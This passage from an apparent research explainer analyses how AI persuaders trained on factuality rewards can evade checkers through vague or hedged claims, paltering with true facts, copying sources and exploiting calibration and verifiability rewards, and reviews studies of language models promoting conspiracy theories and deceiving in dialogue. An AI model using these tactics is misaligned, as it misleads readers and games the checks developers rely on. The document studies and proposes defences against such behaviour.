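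The results suggest that a persuader's answers depend on both its training and its role. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, apparently because they were more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training accepted more as true, so training had weakened the persuaders' recognition of their own fabrications. The models also made more mistakes in role than when asked directly. Penalising forbidden strategies didn't significantly improve recognition, so a persuader can use those strategies less often and still be no better at telling evidence from invention.

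These probes measured errors only on fabricated claims, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would produce the same pattern. In a later experiment, the researchers added real evidence, paraphrases of it, and false versions with a single detail changed. The paraphrases and false versions mattered because the fabricated claims averaged about ten words and the evidence items over 30, so a model could have told them apart by length. A test for drift should likewise mix true and false statements of similar length and style.

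The extraction of fabricated claims wasn't perfect either. In one example, from the trial of a man who shot someone he may have taken for a ghost, the extracted claim was that no one had reported seeing a phantom that night. Under the auditor's instructions, statements about what is absent don't count as fabrications. An auditor should read a sample of the claims before interpreting the answers.

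The auditor can adapt the probes to vague claims by asking for the missing detail instead of a verdict. The auditor should ask the model each question perhaps 20 times, since a figure that appears once may be a guess. The auditor should also put the questions to the untrained version, because training may have made the model less able to recall the fact. The table shows how to interpret the results when the true figure is 48%.

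| Untrained version | Trained persuader, asked directly | Trained persuader, in role | Likely explanation for "people are coming round to the idea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 48% | Evasion |
| 48% | 48% | No stable answer | The role interferes with what the model can otherwise report |
| 48% | No stable answer | No stable answer | Training weakened the model's recall of the fact |
| No stable answer | No stable answer | No stable answer | The model lacked the fact |

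A vague claim isn't honest just because the model doesn't know the exact fact. If the model's answers about support for the charge range from 40% to 55%, "about half of residents support the charge" fits nearly all of them, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues. "People are coming round to the idea" doesn't follow from any of them, because it means that support is rising.

### Matching the hedge to the confidence

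The coding rules compare a hedge with the evidence. In this test, the auditor compares it with the persuader's own confidence, by removing the hedge and asking the persuader how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose the persuader wrote "the new limit may have cut injuries by 40%". If it gives the unhedged claim a 3% probability, the sentence promotes a claim that the persuader itself rates as very unlikely. If it gives 97%, it may have learned to add the hedge because hedged claims are less likely to lose points.

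Few cases will be this clear, because hedges have no fixed probabilities. Jiang and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly how much uncertainty phrases such as "likely" or "I guess" convey. Comparing claims with one another is safer. An honest persuader's hedged claims should, on average, get lower probabilities than the claims it states flatly. Suppose these averages are 55% and 85% in the persuasion-only version, but 80% and 82% in the version with a factuality reward. Readers could then learn almost nothing from the second version's hedges about how sure it is.

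The auditor should ask these questions both directly and in role, as Wei and colleagues did, since a model playing an advocate may report more confidence in its own case. The auditor should also check the probabilities against claims with known answers. About 80% of the claims that the model rates at 80% should be true. A persuader that hedges in line with its stated confidence may still mislead readers if that confidence is badly calibrated, for example if only half of its 80% claims are true. Its hedges are then sincere but too weak, and the remedy is to improve its calibration rather than penalize hedging.

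## How far claim-level accuracy overstates truthfulness

Suppose training on a factuality reward raises a persuader's claim-level accuracy from 78% to 90%, but the persuader also drifts toward vague, hedged or unverifiable claims. Its messages could now be either more truthful than before or less, because the accuracy figure leaves out every assertion the checker didn't score. Even if every assertion is true, the messages can still lead readers to a false conclusion.

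### What the unscored assertions could change

Let s be the scorable share of a message and a its claim-level accuracy. Claims that the checker scored and rated true then make up a share sa of all assertions. The unscored assertions make up 1 − s, and anywhere from none to all of them could be true. If the checker's ratings are correct, the true share of all assertions, t, lies between

sa and sa + (1 − s)

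The table shows these bounds for the persuader above, assuming it makes 20 assertions per message.

| | Before factuality training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scored claims | 18 | 10 |
| Scored claims rated true | 14 | 9 |
| Reported accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| Lowest possible true share | 70% | 45% |
| Highest possible true share | 80% | 95% |

The gap between the bounds is 1 − s, so it grows from 10 points to 50 as the scorable share falls. The share of claims that are true could have dropped by as much as 35 points or risen by as much as 25. Training improved the text by removing three of the four claims that the checker rated false, but the number rated true also fell, from 14 to nine.

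If a share u of the unscored assertions is true, then t = sa + (1 − s)u, and reported accuracy exceeds the true share by

a − t = (1 − s)(a − u)

Accuracy therefore overstates truthfulness when unscored assertions are true less often than scored ones, and the error grows as more assertions go unscored. If half of the unscored assertions are true both before and after training, the share of all assertions that are true falls from 75% to 70%, while reported accuracy rises by 12 points. The persuader has become more truthful only if over 62.5% of unscored assertions are true, assuming that percentage is the same before and after training.

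An auditor can narrow the bounds by trying to settle the unscored assertions by hand. If the auditor settles six of the ten and finds four true and two false, the true share lies between 65% and 85%. These calculations should use total counts from all messages, including those with no scored claims, which some published accuracy averages leave out.

### Assertions with no settled truth value

Some unscored assertions may be neither true nor false. "Injuries fell dramatically" is a borderline case if injuries fell by 8%, and people disagree about whether a value judgement such as "a charge is the fairest way to share the road" can be true at all. The bounds still hold if truth comes in degrees, as Lakoff proposed, because each unscored assertion adds between 0 and 1 to the count of true ones.

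If value judgements have no truth value, the auditor has to decide whether to count them. Suppose three of the ten unscored assertions are value judgements. Counting them as not true puts the share of true assertions between 45% and 80%, while leaving them out puts it between 53% and 94%. Leaving them out lets a persuader improve its figure by turning false claims into value judgements, so the auditor should also report how many value judgements there are.

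It can also be hard to tell true claims from unverifiable ones. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes an audit of 150 texts that language models had written about recent topics, to test whether other models would find them credible. The auditors rated 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. Reporting only the share of false texts would give 0%, although the auditors confirmed just 76% as true. Agreement between the auditors was low (a kappa of 0.15), and they disagreed only about whether texts were true or unverifiable. Two auditors could therefore agree on every falsehood and still report quite different shares of texts that can be scored.

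### Claims that matter more than others

Even a score that measures the share of all assertions that are true gives a passing remark as much weight as the central claim. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using answers to 6,733 questions. A language model removed or falsified the single most important piece of information in each answer, changing as little else as possible. In one answer, it made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. The precision score from FActScore hardly changed when the key information was missing, and fell by only about 5% to 7% when it was wrong.

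As a remedy, Wanner and colleagues propose having a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, then calculating precision for the vital claims alone. A stricter version flags the whole answer if any vital claim is unsupported. The labels don't depend on whether the claims are correct.

In persuasion, a claim's importance depends on how much it changes the reader's mind. Suppose the ten unscored assertions in the example produce 70% of the message's effect, and the ten scored claims produce the other 30% in equal parts. The 90% accuracy figure covers only the scored claims, so true assertions could account for anywhere between 27% and 97% of the effect.

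Researchers would need experiments to estimate these weights, such as removing one assertion at a time and measuring belief again. There is little reason to give false checkable claims more weight than true ones, since Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that telling a model to fabricate made it more persuasive. No comparable estimate seems to exist for vague claims.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) gets its weights more easily, by giving several strong models the same question and weighting each claim by how many of their answers include it. This may work for encyclopedic answers but would probably work badly for persuasive text. An invented poll would get little weight because it would not appear in the other models' answers, even if it was the claim that convinced the reader.

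### Misleading readers with true claims

None of these corrections helps if the claims are true but lead the reader to a false conclusion. In the earlier example, road injuries fell by 8% across a town after it cut its speed limit. If they fell by 60% on one street, a persuader could write, "On Mill Road, injuries fell by 60% after the town cut its limit to 20." A checker can easily confirm this, but a reader may conclude that injuries fell sharply across the town.

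Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which means passively failing to disclose something relevant. In the paper's example, a recruiter with only one suitable candidate for a job tells her that the firm received more than 100 applications and that he interviewed the ten strongest applicants. Both statements are true, but they falsely suggest that he could easily hire someone else.

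| Form of deception | Example | Effect on a precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Lying by commission | "Injuries across the town fell by 60%." | Lowers it |
| Lying by omission | A reader assumes that injuries fell sharply, and the persuader doesn't correct this | None |
| Paltering | "On Mill Road, injuries fell by 60%." | Raises it, unless it is already 100% |

A vague claim avoids the penalty for a false one, but paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can earn the persuader the same credit as an honest true statement. Paltering also raises the share of claims that can be scored, so a test for drift toward vague or unverifiable claims would count it as an improvement.

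In the negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues, people who paltered did about as well as those who lied by commission. The experiments involved more than 1,750 participants, according to Time, and in one study more than half of the business executives admitted to paltering. People who were misled judged paltering and lying about equally unethical once they found out, but those who paltered found it easier to justify, since they could tell themselves that each statement was true. A factuality reward favours paltering over lying even when the persuader has no such motive.

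*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how a language model that produces only true statements could still mislead people by choosing facts that support one side, leaving out others, or presenting information in a way that invites an unwarranted inference.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a persuader can mislead with mostly accurate claims. It reports the conspiracy studies described earlier, and the researchers revised it in July as *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. GPT-4o argued for or against a theory that each participant was unsure about, having rated it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely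 true).

In the second study, the prompt for promoting a theory explicitly allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers removed this permission and told the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

To measure accuracy, the July version used a language model to extract about 35 factual claims per conversation, leaving out opinions, advice and rhetoric. A classifier then removed generalities, inferences, value judgements and truisms, among other things, which left 12 or 13 claims per conversation that were concrete enough to check. A model with web search rated these from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

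| When GPT-4o argued for the theory | Invention allowed | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Mean veracity rating of checkable claims | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average change in belief, in points | +11.9 | +4.55 |

With the accuracy instruction, the claims were much more accurate and the persuasive effect fell by about 60%, but participants still believed the theories more than before.

Roughly two thirds of the extracted claims don't count toward the veracity rating. If those uncounted claims could have any rating from 0 to 100, the average for all 35 claims under the accuracy instruction could be anywhere from about 31 to 95. The January version averaged the ratings of all extracted claims and got higher figures, 77 without the instruction and 90 with it. The claims that the July analysis leaves out must therefore have been rated higher on average than those it counts, unless other changes to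 the analysis explain the difference. Truisms and safe generalities are easy to rate as true, so counting them can make a persuader look more accurate. In the second study, the choice of which claims to count changed the figure by almost ten points for the same conversations.

Accurate conversations could also be persuasive. In the January analysis, the quarter of conversations with the highest average veracity raised belief by 9.7 points when the prompt allowed invention and 8.2 points when it required accuracy. But the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy within each study, so the theories in these conversations may have had more true evidence in their favour.

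In the January analysis, the third study's claims for the theories had an average rating of 90 and its claims against them 91, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the two sets of conversations moved people in opposite directions. If a theory is false, only the conversations against it bring people closer to the truth, but the ratings don't show which conversations those are.

Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth, the accuracy of individual claims, from global truth, the accuracy of the overall conclusion those claims lead a reader to draw. Claim-level accuracy measures only local truth, so a conversation can score well on it and still be globally false if it emphasises suspicious facts and leaves out the context that explains them.

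The size of the effect is uncertain. The third study was exploratory, and its participants were on average about 11 years younger than those in the second, so the difference in belief change may partly reflect the different samples. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both studies, so the younger sample wasn't simply harder to persuade. Some conspiracy theories may also be true, and one topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A rise in belief in those theories isn't necessarily an error.

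These results also come from prompting, not training, and a training run could reward whichever true but misleading claims work best. The July version adds a fourth study with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but their prompts allowed them to invent evidence, so we don't know how well they would mislead people under the accuracy instruction.

### When accuracy understates truthfulness

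Claim-level accuracy can also be too low, especially if the checker counts claims it can't confirm as unsupported. If VeriScore's error rates in the audit by Amatya and colleagues (3% for accepted claims, 35% for rejected ones) applied to the example, the accuracy of the scored claims would be about 83% before training and 91% after. The improvement would shrink from 12 points to eight, because before training the persuader made more claims that the checker could wrongly reject. Those error rates come from answers to factual questions, though, and may differ for campaign messages. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found significant weaknesses in language models as fact-checkers, particularly on factual statements and in underrepresented languages.

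Many unscored assertions are also true. Russell's point that vague beliefs are more likely to be right suggests that u could be higher than a, in which case the accuracy figure would be too low even if the checker made no mistakes. If 95% of the unscored assertions were true after training, the true share would be 92.5%, slightly above the reported 90%. Assuming that all unscored assertions are false would be as big a mistake as ignoring them. But a vague assertion can be true and still mislead. "Injuries fell" is true of the town, but a reader who has just read about Mill Road may think they fell by 60%.

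The accuracy instruction also changed the model's overall argument in some conversations, as well as the wording of individual claims. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. In the 60 of these that the researchers read, the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

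Even where the model did argue as told, the instruction reduced its effect by about a third, so requiring each claim to be true does limit which conclusions a persuader can support. The limit is probably stricter for a theory with strong evidence against it than for a congestion charge, where each side has plenty of facts to use.

### Measuring readers' beliefs

A more direct approach is to test whether reading a message makes people's beliefs more or less accurate. An auditor could ask readers how much injuries fell across the whole town, both before and after they read the message about Mill Road. The true answer is 8%. If a reader guesses 5% beforehand and 30% afterwards, the error has grown from 3 percentage points to 22. This measure counts the harm the same way whether a false statistic, a vague claim or a true fact about one street misled the reader. The auditor should calculate each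 reader's error before averaging so that high and low guesses don't cancel out.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built a measure like this, which they call belief misalignment. They simulated conversations in which one language model tried to persuade another, for example by convincing a buyer to view a house. The facts, such as whether the house has a garage, are coded as 0 or 1. The measure is

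M = (D_after − D_before) / n

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the listener's beliefs and the facts, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. M is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth. An auditor may want to leave out the division by n, since a speaker could otherwise improve its score by adding harmless messages.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the share of messages that contained false information. With so few conversations, the exact ranking of measures is uncertain, but the results for different tasks also suggest that counting falsehoods can be a poor way to measure deception. Of the four tasks, asking for a charitable donation produced the lowest share of false messages but the highest belief misalignment, while bargaining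 over items produced the reverse.

In these experiments, a language model also estimated the listener's beliefs, so the measure could miss messages that mislead people but not models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* measured accuracy in human participants. In its first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's answer, right or wrong. Accuracy was 51% before this conversation and 47% after, but average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

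Accuracy couldn't have changed much in this experiment, because the model argued for the wrong answer about as often as for the right one. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because the students became much surer of answers that were no more likely to be correct. An auditor should measure confidence as well as accuracy, since a persuader that makes readers certain of a false belief they already held harms them without changing their answers.

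Asking readers whether they were misled is also a poor way to measure truthfulness. Across the experiments, participants who weren't told the correct answers were persuaded 48% of the time by a model that had always been wrong and 38% of the time by one that had always been right. In the conspiracy study, when GPT-4o could invent evidence, participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them and about equally unbiased.

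Belief accuracy is also an imperfect measure. The auditor can ask only about facts with known answers, so the measure can't show whether readers are right to support the charge. A persuader may also mislead readers on a point the auditor didn't ask about. And a false claim can bring a reader closer to the truth by accident. For example, someone who thinks injuries rose by 10% may read that they fell by 40%, only half believe it, and settle on a fall of 8%. Claim-level accuracy is therefore still worth reporting.

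Two other measures partly measure the same problem. *Beyond Precision* rates facts from 1 to 5 for relevance to a question and importance to the topic, then checks whether an answer includes the highest-rated ones. If the question was how the new limit affected injuries in the town, the 8% figure would probably be among them, and the Mill Road message would lose points for omitting it. Liang and colleagues compare the probability a model assigns to a statement with whether the model explicitly claims it is true. This can detect a model that makes claims without regard to what it believes, but a persuader that palters would pass, because it believes each statement it makes.

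| Measure | Detects a false claim made vague? | Detects paltering? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level accuracy | No | No | Covers only scored claims |
| Bounds on the true share | Yes, because they widen | No | Can be too wide to be useful |
| Precision for vital claims | Only if it includes unscored claims | No | Someone has to decide what is vital |
| Recall of key facts | Yes, if the fact is on the list | Yes, if the missing context is on the list | Depends on the list |
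| Readers' belief accuracy | Yes, if it misleads readers about a tested fact | Yes, on the same condition | Needs questions with known answers |

### What to print beside the accuracy figure

A developer who reports claim-level accuracy should also report the counts behind it and at least one measure of what readers believed afterwards. The report for the persuader in the example might look like this. The baseline is the version trained only to persuade, an auditor has tried to determine by hand whether the unscored assertions are true, and the figures for readers' errors are invented.

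| | Before factuality training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| Scored claims per message | 14 true, 4 false | 9 true, 1 false |
| Unscored assertions per message | 1 true, 1 unsettled | 4 true, 2 false, 4 unsettled |
| True share of all assertions | 75% to 80% | 65% to 85% |
| Change in readers' average error on fact questions | 2 points smaller | 5 points larger |

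The full table shows a smaller improvement than the first row alone suggests. Known false assertions fall only from four per message to three, because two of the unscored assertions are also false. Readers learn something from the earlier version despite its false claims, but the later version leaves them further from the truth than they were before reading it.

The developer should also name the checker and explain how it handles claims it can't rate, since that choice alone can change accuracy by tens of points. The developer should report the share of messages with no scored claims, the checker's error rates on a hand-coded sample from this persuader, and how often the human coders agreed. It should also state who wrote the fact questions and whether they saw the persuader's messages first. Someone who writes the questions beforehand can't choose the ones on which the persuader does well,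 but may miss the subjects on which it misleads people most. A small second set, written after reading the messages and reported separately, would help cover those subjects.

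## Changing the reward so that evasion stops paying

Publishing the counts behind an accuracy figure can reveal evasion but doesn't stop the persuader from learning it. Under the incentive condition derived earlier, a vague claim increases the persuader's total reward when it gains more from the checker than it loses in persuasion. A developer can therefore lower the reward for vague claims or raise it for precise ones. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from models that answer questions. Every change also gives the persuader something new to exploit.

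### Charging for claims nobody can score

The most direct change is to count unscorable assertions as unsupported instead of dropping them. The model then gains nothing by making a false claim vague, but an honest "may" or a reasonable forecast is penalized as heavily as an invented poll.

A milder version separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't settle. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows the verdict "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient". Without this rule, a judge tends to mark such claims as refuted, which inflates the measured rate of false claims.

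A reward could subtract c points for a refuted claim and a smaller amount, q, for an unsettled one. Suppose a precise claim has a 60% chance of being supported, a 10% chance of being refuted and a 30% chance of remaining unsettled. If c is 1 and q is 0.3, its expected penalty is 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, which is lower than the 0.3 penalty that a vague claim always receives.

For this to hold in general, q must be greater than c times the chance that the evidence refutes the claim, given that it settles the claim. That chance is 0.1/0.7 here, or about 14%. For a claim with even odds, q must be more than half of c. A small penalty therefore protects honest hedges but still lets the persuader gain by making its most doubtful claims vague.

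*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) penalises unverifiable claims through the score for the whole answer. The model lists its claims before a final answer is written from them. An automated judge rates the claims on relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. If any rating is below a threshold, the answer scores −1. Otherwise, each correct claim adds 0.4 and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has at least a 60% chance of being correct.

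The trained model reached 84.4% accuracy on one set of factual questions, compared with 77.1% reported for the Meta method. The comparison is rough because VeriScore extracted the claims for the Meta method, while Liu and Wang's model listed its own. The fixed penalty of −1 for failing the verifiability test would also give a persuader a loophole. A message with ten verifiable claims, three of them correct, earns 3 × 0.4 − 7 × 0.6 = −3, so the persuader would score better by failing the test on purpose.

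All of these penalties depend on a complete list of assertions. A persuader could learn to make its point through anecdotes, analogies or questions such as "Why does the council ignore its own residents?", and an extractor may not list the assertions these imply.

### Paying for supported claims

A developer can instead add a reward for each supported claim, as the Meta reward does with its detail term. Replacing a vague claim with a supported one then increases the reward.

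*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The researchers first tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. They then rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original model's answer, capped at 1, which made the answers longer.

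The cap removes the incentive to keep adding filler, because claims beyond the original number add no reward. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article. Such a model would score very well on both accuracy and detail.

Filtering out irrelevant claims before counting helps, but the filter makes mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues checked one against human labels, it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A persuader under this filter could lose credit for background that readers need. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a narrower test for trivially true sentences. A sentence gets no credit if it follows from the question alone, because it gives the reader no new information.

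### Necessary and correct

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORK, a reward that combines a test of relevance with a test of truth. FORK is meant for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where developers often reward a model for covering the points on a checklist, or rubric. Rewarding coverage alone encourages the model to add text, with little penalty for padding or mistakes.

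FORK uses a language model to split an answer into units of about one sentence and match them to the rubric. Each point on the rubric has one credit, which the units that contribute to it share equally. If three units make the same point, each gets a third. The grader then sets a threshold for that answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold. A separate check decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is

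P = (1/n) · Σ NᵢCᵢ

where n is the number of units, Nᵢ is 1 if unit i is necessary, and Cᵢ is 1 if it is correct. Recall, R, is the weighted share of the rubric that the answer covers. The reward combines the two:

F_β = (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

With β at 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a higher β gives more weight to recall.

A vague sentence still counts as one of the n units, so vagueness doesn't exclude it from the score. Hedging doesn't help either, because under the grader's instructions a hedge such as "may" still asserts that an effect is real, so it "does not lower the bar". The grader can also mark claims it can't confirm as "uncertain" and units that assert nothing checkable as "na". Anyone adapting FORK to persuasion should count neither verdict as correct, because otherwise the score will again reward claims that can't be checked.

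Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, and GPT-5.4 judged the results on 1,391 others.

| | Untrained model | Coverage reward | FORK (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 22.6% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Precision | 46.6% | 25.5% | 53.2% |
| Win rate against the untrained model | – | 3.1% | 68.0% |
| Average length | 2,432 | 9,195 | 3,533 |

The paper's abstract compares the 68.0% with 10.6%, which comes from a stronger version of the coverage reward. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8%, matching the recall under the coverage reward, and precision was 49.0%. On science questions, FORK's precision was 45.1%, compared with 33.5% for the coverage reward.

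Much of the improvement came from removing padding. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 for the coverage reward and 4.81 for FORK. FORK therefore avoided the coverage reward's damage but didn't make answers more correct than before training.

None of these models was trying to persuade anyone. FORK counts sentences rather than claims, so a persuader could pack five vague appeals into one long sentence and have only one unit counted against it. The rubric also determines which honest statements count as necessary. If it lists only arguments for the congestion charge, a persuader that volunteers that just 48% of residents support the charge will lose precision, because that statement counts as unnecessary. The rubric should therefore include the main facts against the assigned position.

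### Named sources and closed evidence

A rule that every statistic must name its source is simple to apply. The checker opens the source and looks for the number, so an invented figure can no longer pass just because a search finds nothing about it. But if the rule covers only statistics, the persuader can change "shops on car-free streets take 17% more" to "shops on car-free streets do far better" and need no source. The reward therefore also has to penalize vague claims.

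*Nomad* (2026) scores the claims in research reports partly by checking their citations. A claim gets 0.25 if the system can't retrieve the cited content, and zero if the retrieved content doesn't support the claim. The researchers give partial credit because an unavailable source doesn't contradict the claim. If this score were used as a training reward, a false statistic would earn more by citing an unobtainable report than by citing a public one that doesn't support it. Giving both cases zero would remove that incentive, but would also penalize an honest writer whose source is a book or behind a paywall. The persuader could also cite a real but unreliable source.

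A stricter approach is to limit the persuader to a supplied set of evidence. The checker then only has to decide whether a claim follows from that evidence, not whether it is true. "Experts increasingly agree" fails unless the evidence includes a survey of experts, and a claim about the mayor's private motives fails unless the evidence includes her own account of them.

The Old Bailey game used by Wei and colleagues has such a list for every trial, but their penalty covered only some departures from it and left out vague characterisations. To close that gap, a developer could also penalise the unsupported claims in the auditor's second list. Many of these are conclusions drawn from real evidence, though, so penalising all of them would stop a prosecutor from arguing a case. Penalising inferences less than invented claims would be a reasonable compromise.

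A persuader restricted to supplied facts can still distort them or choose only the convenient ones. Because the list is closed, though, the developer can count the inconvenient facts the persuader left out. The persuader can also score well by copying the supplied text. *Copying Is Not Grounding* treats this as reward hacking, and cites research on AI search engines in which more precise citations came with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. The restriction also penalizes true statements that aren't on the list, including corrections of mistakes in the list.

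### Scoring hedges and forecasts

Penalising every hedge discourages honest caution, so a developer might prefer to test whether each hedge fits the facts. This requires a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines as one whose expected value is best when the stated confidence matches the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence, z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better.

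The checker first has to turn hedging phrases into numerical confidence levels. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used one language model to generate hedging phrases and a second to put each phrase into 20 sentences. Evaluators then scored how confident each sentence sounded. The sentences were unverifiable, so evaluators couldn't base their scores on whether a sentence was true. The researchers fitted a distribution to the scores for each phrase (up to 180), so a phrase such as "probably" has a range of confidence levels instead of a single value.

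A reward for both accuracy and honest confidence can still go wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse rewards that depend on the stated confidence and on whether the answer is right. One family gives

1 − k(1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −kc² for an incorrect one

where k is the weight on honest confidence. A model with probability p of being right does best to state c = p, and then expects p − kp(1 − p). If k is 2 and p is 0.3, that comes to −0.12. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence, which earns about zero. Tan and colleagues prove that this family is safe from such hacking only if k is at most 1, and report that selective hacking did arise on practical datasets under unsafe rewards.

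With k at 1, the expected reward for an honest statement is p². Suppose the persuader writes that a new speed limit "may have cut injuries by 40%", although it thinks this has only a 3% chance of being true. If the checker reads "may" as 50%, the expected reward is

0.03 × 0.75 − 0.97 × 0.25 = −0.22

Leaving the claim out earns zero, so the misleading hedge now carries an expected penalty. If the persuader writes that there is "a very small chance" of such a fall, and the checker reads this as 3%, the expected penalty disappears. That is fair to an honest writer, but it also lets a persuader arguing against the congestion charge warn of "a very small chance" that the fee will rise to £50, with almost no penalty if the warning is false. Readers may remember the £50 but not how unlikely it was said to be. FORK's correctness check would reject such a claim unless the grader could confirm it,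 but it would also reject many honest hedges.

Training on accuracy and confidence together may make hedges disappear. When Liu and Wang added a Brier term to their reward for correct claims, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims were correct by then, so high confidence usually drew little penalty. The training method also compared whole answers, and the differences in their scores came more from which claims they made than from how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

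Training confidence in a separate stage worked better. Liu and Wang first trained the model on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence, then trained it for accuracy without letting that reward affect the words and numbers that expressed confidence. In the final model, a correct claim had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the best joint version and 50% by chance. This is still a weak basis for judging individual hedges.

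The same scoring rule can be applied to forecasts, but only after the outcome is known. A developer can't hold up a training run until the end of 2028 to find out whether traffic fell by 10%. The developer could instead use past cases, giving the persuader only documents from before 2023 and scoring its forecasts for 2024. But the persuader's original training data might include the outcomes, which would make its forecasts look better than they are.

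The persuader also chooses what to forecast. "There will still be traffic in 2028" earns nearly 1 with k at 1, while an honest forecast with a 60% chance of coming true earns 0.36 on average. The rule therefore rewards safe, empty forecasts unless the developer specifies the questions. The rule also needs a penalty for forecasts with no date or quantity, since those would never be scored.

### Paying for what listeners end up believing

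All of these rules judge the persuader's words. Abdulhai and colleagues instead trained a model on their measure of belief misalignment, which is positive if a conversation leaves the listener further from the truth. Such a reward gives no advantage to vague claims or selected true facts that mislead the listener about a fact the measure covers.

They tested this in the house-viewing task, where the seller knows the true values of five features of the house. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and evaluated it on 2,400 others.

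| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained on preferences for low misalignment and high task reward | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best version's misalignment score was 77.6% lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned model's. It was trained from a model without instruction tuning, which scored 0.42, so training reduced the score by about 74%. Both percentages depend on how the raw measure, which can be negative, was rescaled to the published range of 0 to 1, so they don't show what share of deceptive statements disappeared.

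Abdulhai and colleagues say the training didn't significantly sacrifice task performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter. Results also varied widely between conversations. The method section describes a combined reward, but the results label the best version only as minimising deception, so it is unclear how much that version was rewarded for persuading the buyer. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reduced deception less but barely affected task performance.

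Prompting a model to be truthful was less reliable. With the prompt, misalignment rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for a larger Llama model but fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for a Gemma model.

The training reward and the final test used the same measure, and a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs in both. The seller may therefore have learned wordings that inform this model more than they would a person. A seller could also describe the five features accurately and still mislead the buyer about the neighbours. For a real campaign, the developer would need to choose many factual questions, keep some out of training, and test the results on people. Even then, the reward could punish an honest speaker whose true statement leads a listener to a conclusion the speaker couldn't have foreseen.

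### One message under three rules

Suppose the persuader writes this:

"The council plans to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the centre. People are coming round to the idea. Experts increasingly agree that charges like this work. Shops tend to do well when the traffic goes."

Only the sentence about the £6 charge can be scored, and it is true, so a checker that drops the rest gives the message 100% precision. The persuader could instead have sent that sentence alone, or replaced the three vague sentences with precise facts: in the only poll, 48% of residents supported the charge; in a similar city, traffic fell by 10%; and shop takings there didn't change.

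For FORK, suppose the rubric has four equally weighted points: the daily charge, the share of residents in favour, the measured effect on traffic and the measured effect on shops. For the belief-based reward, suppose a reader initially guesses that 45% of residents support the charge, which is off by 3 percentage points. The reader guesses 60% after the vague message and 47% after the precise one.

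| Score | Vague message | £6 sentence alone | Precise message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, unscorable claims dropped | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, unscorable claims count as unsupported | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Reduction in the reader's error | −9 points | 0 points | 2 points |

Counting unscorable claims as unsupported removes the reward for vagueness, but it gives a message that says almost nothing the same score as one that gives the facts. FORK and the belief-based reward both favour the precise message.

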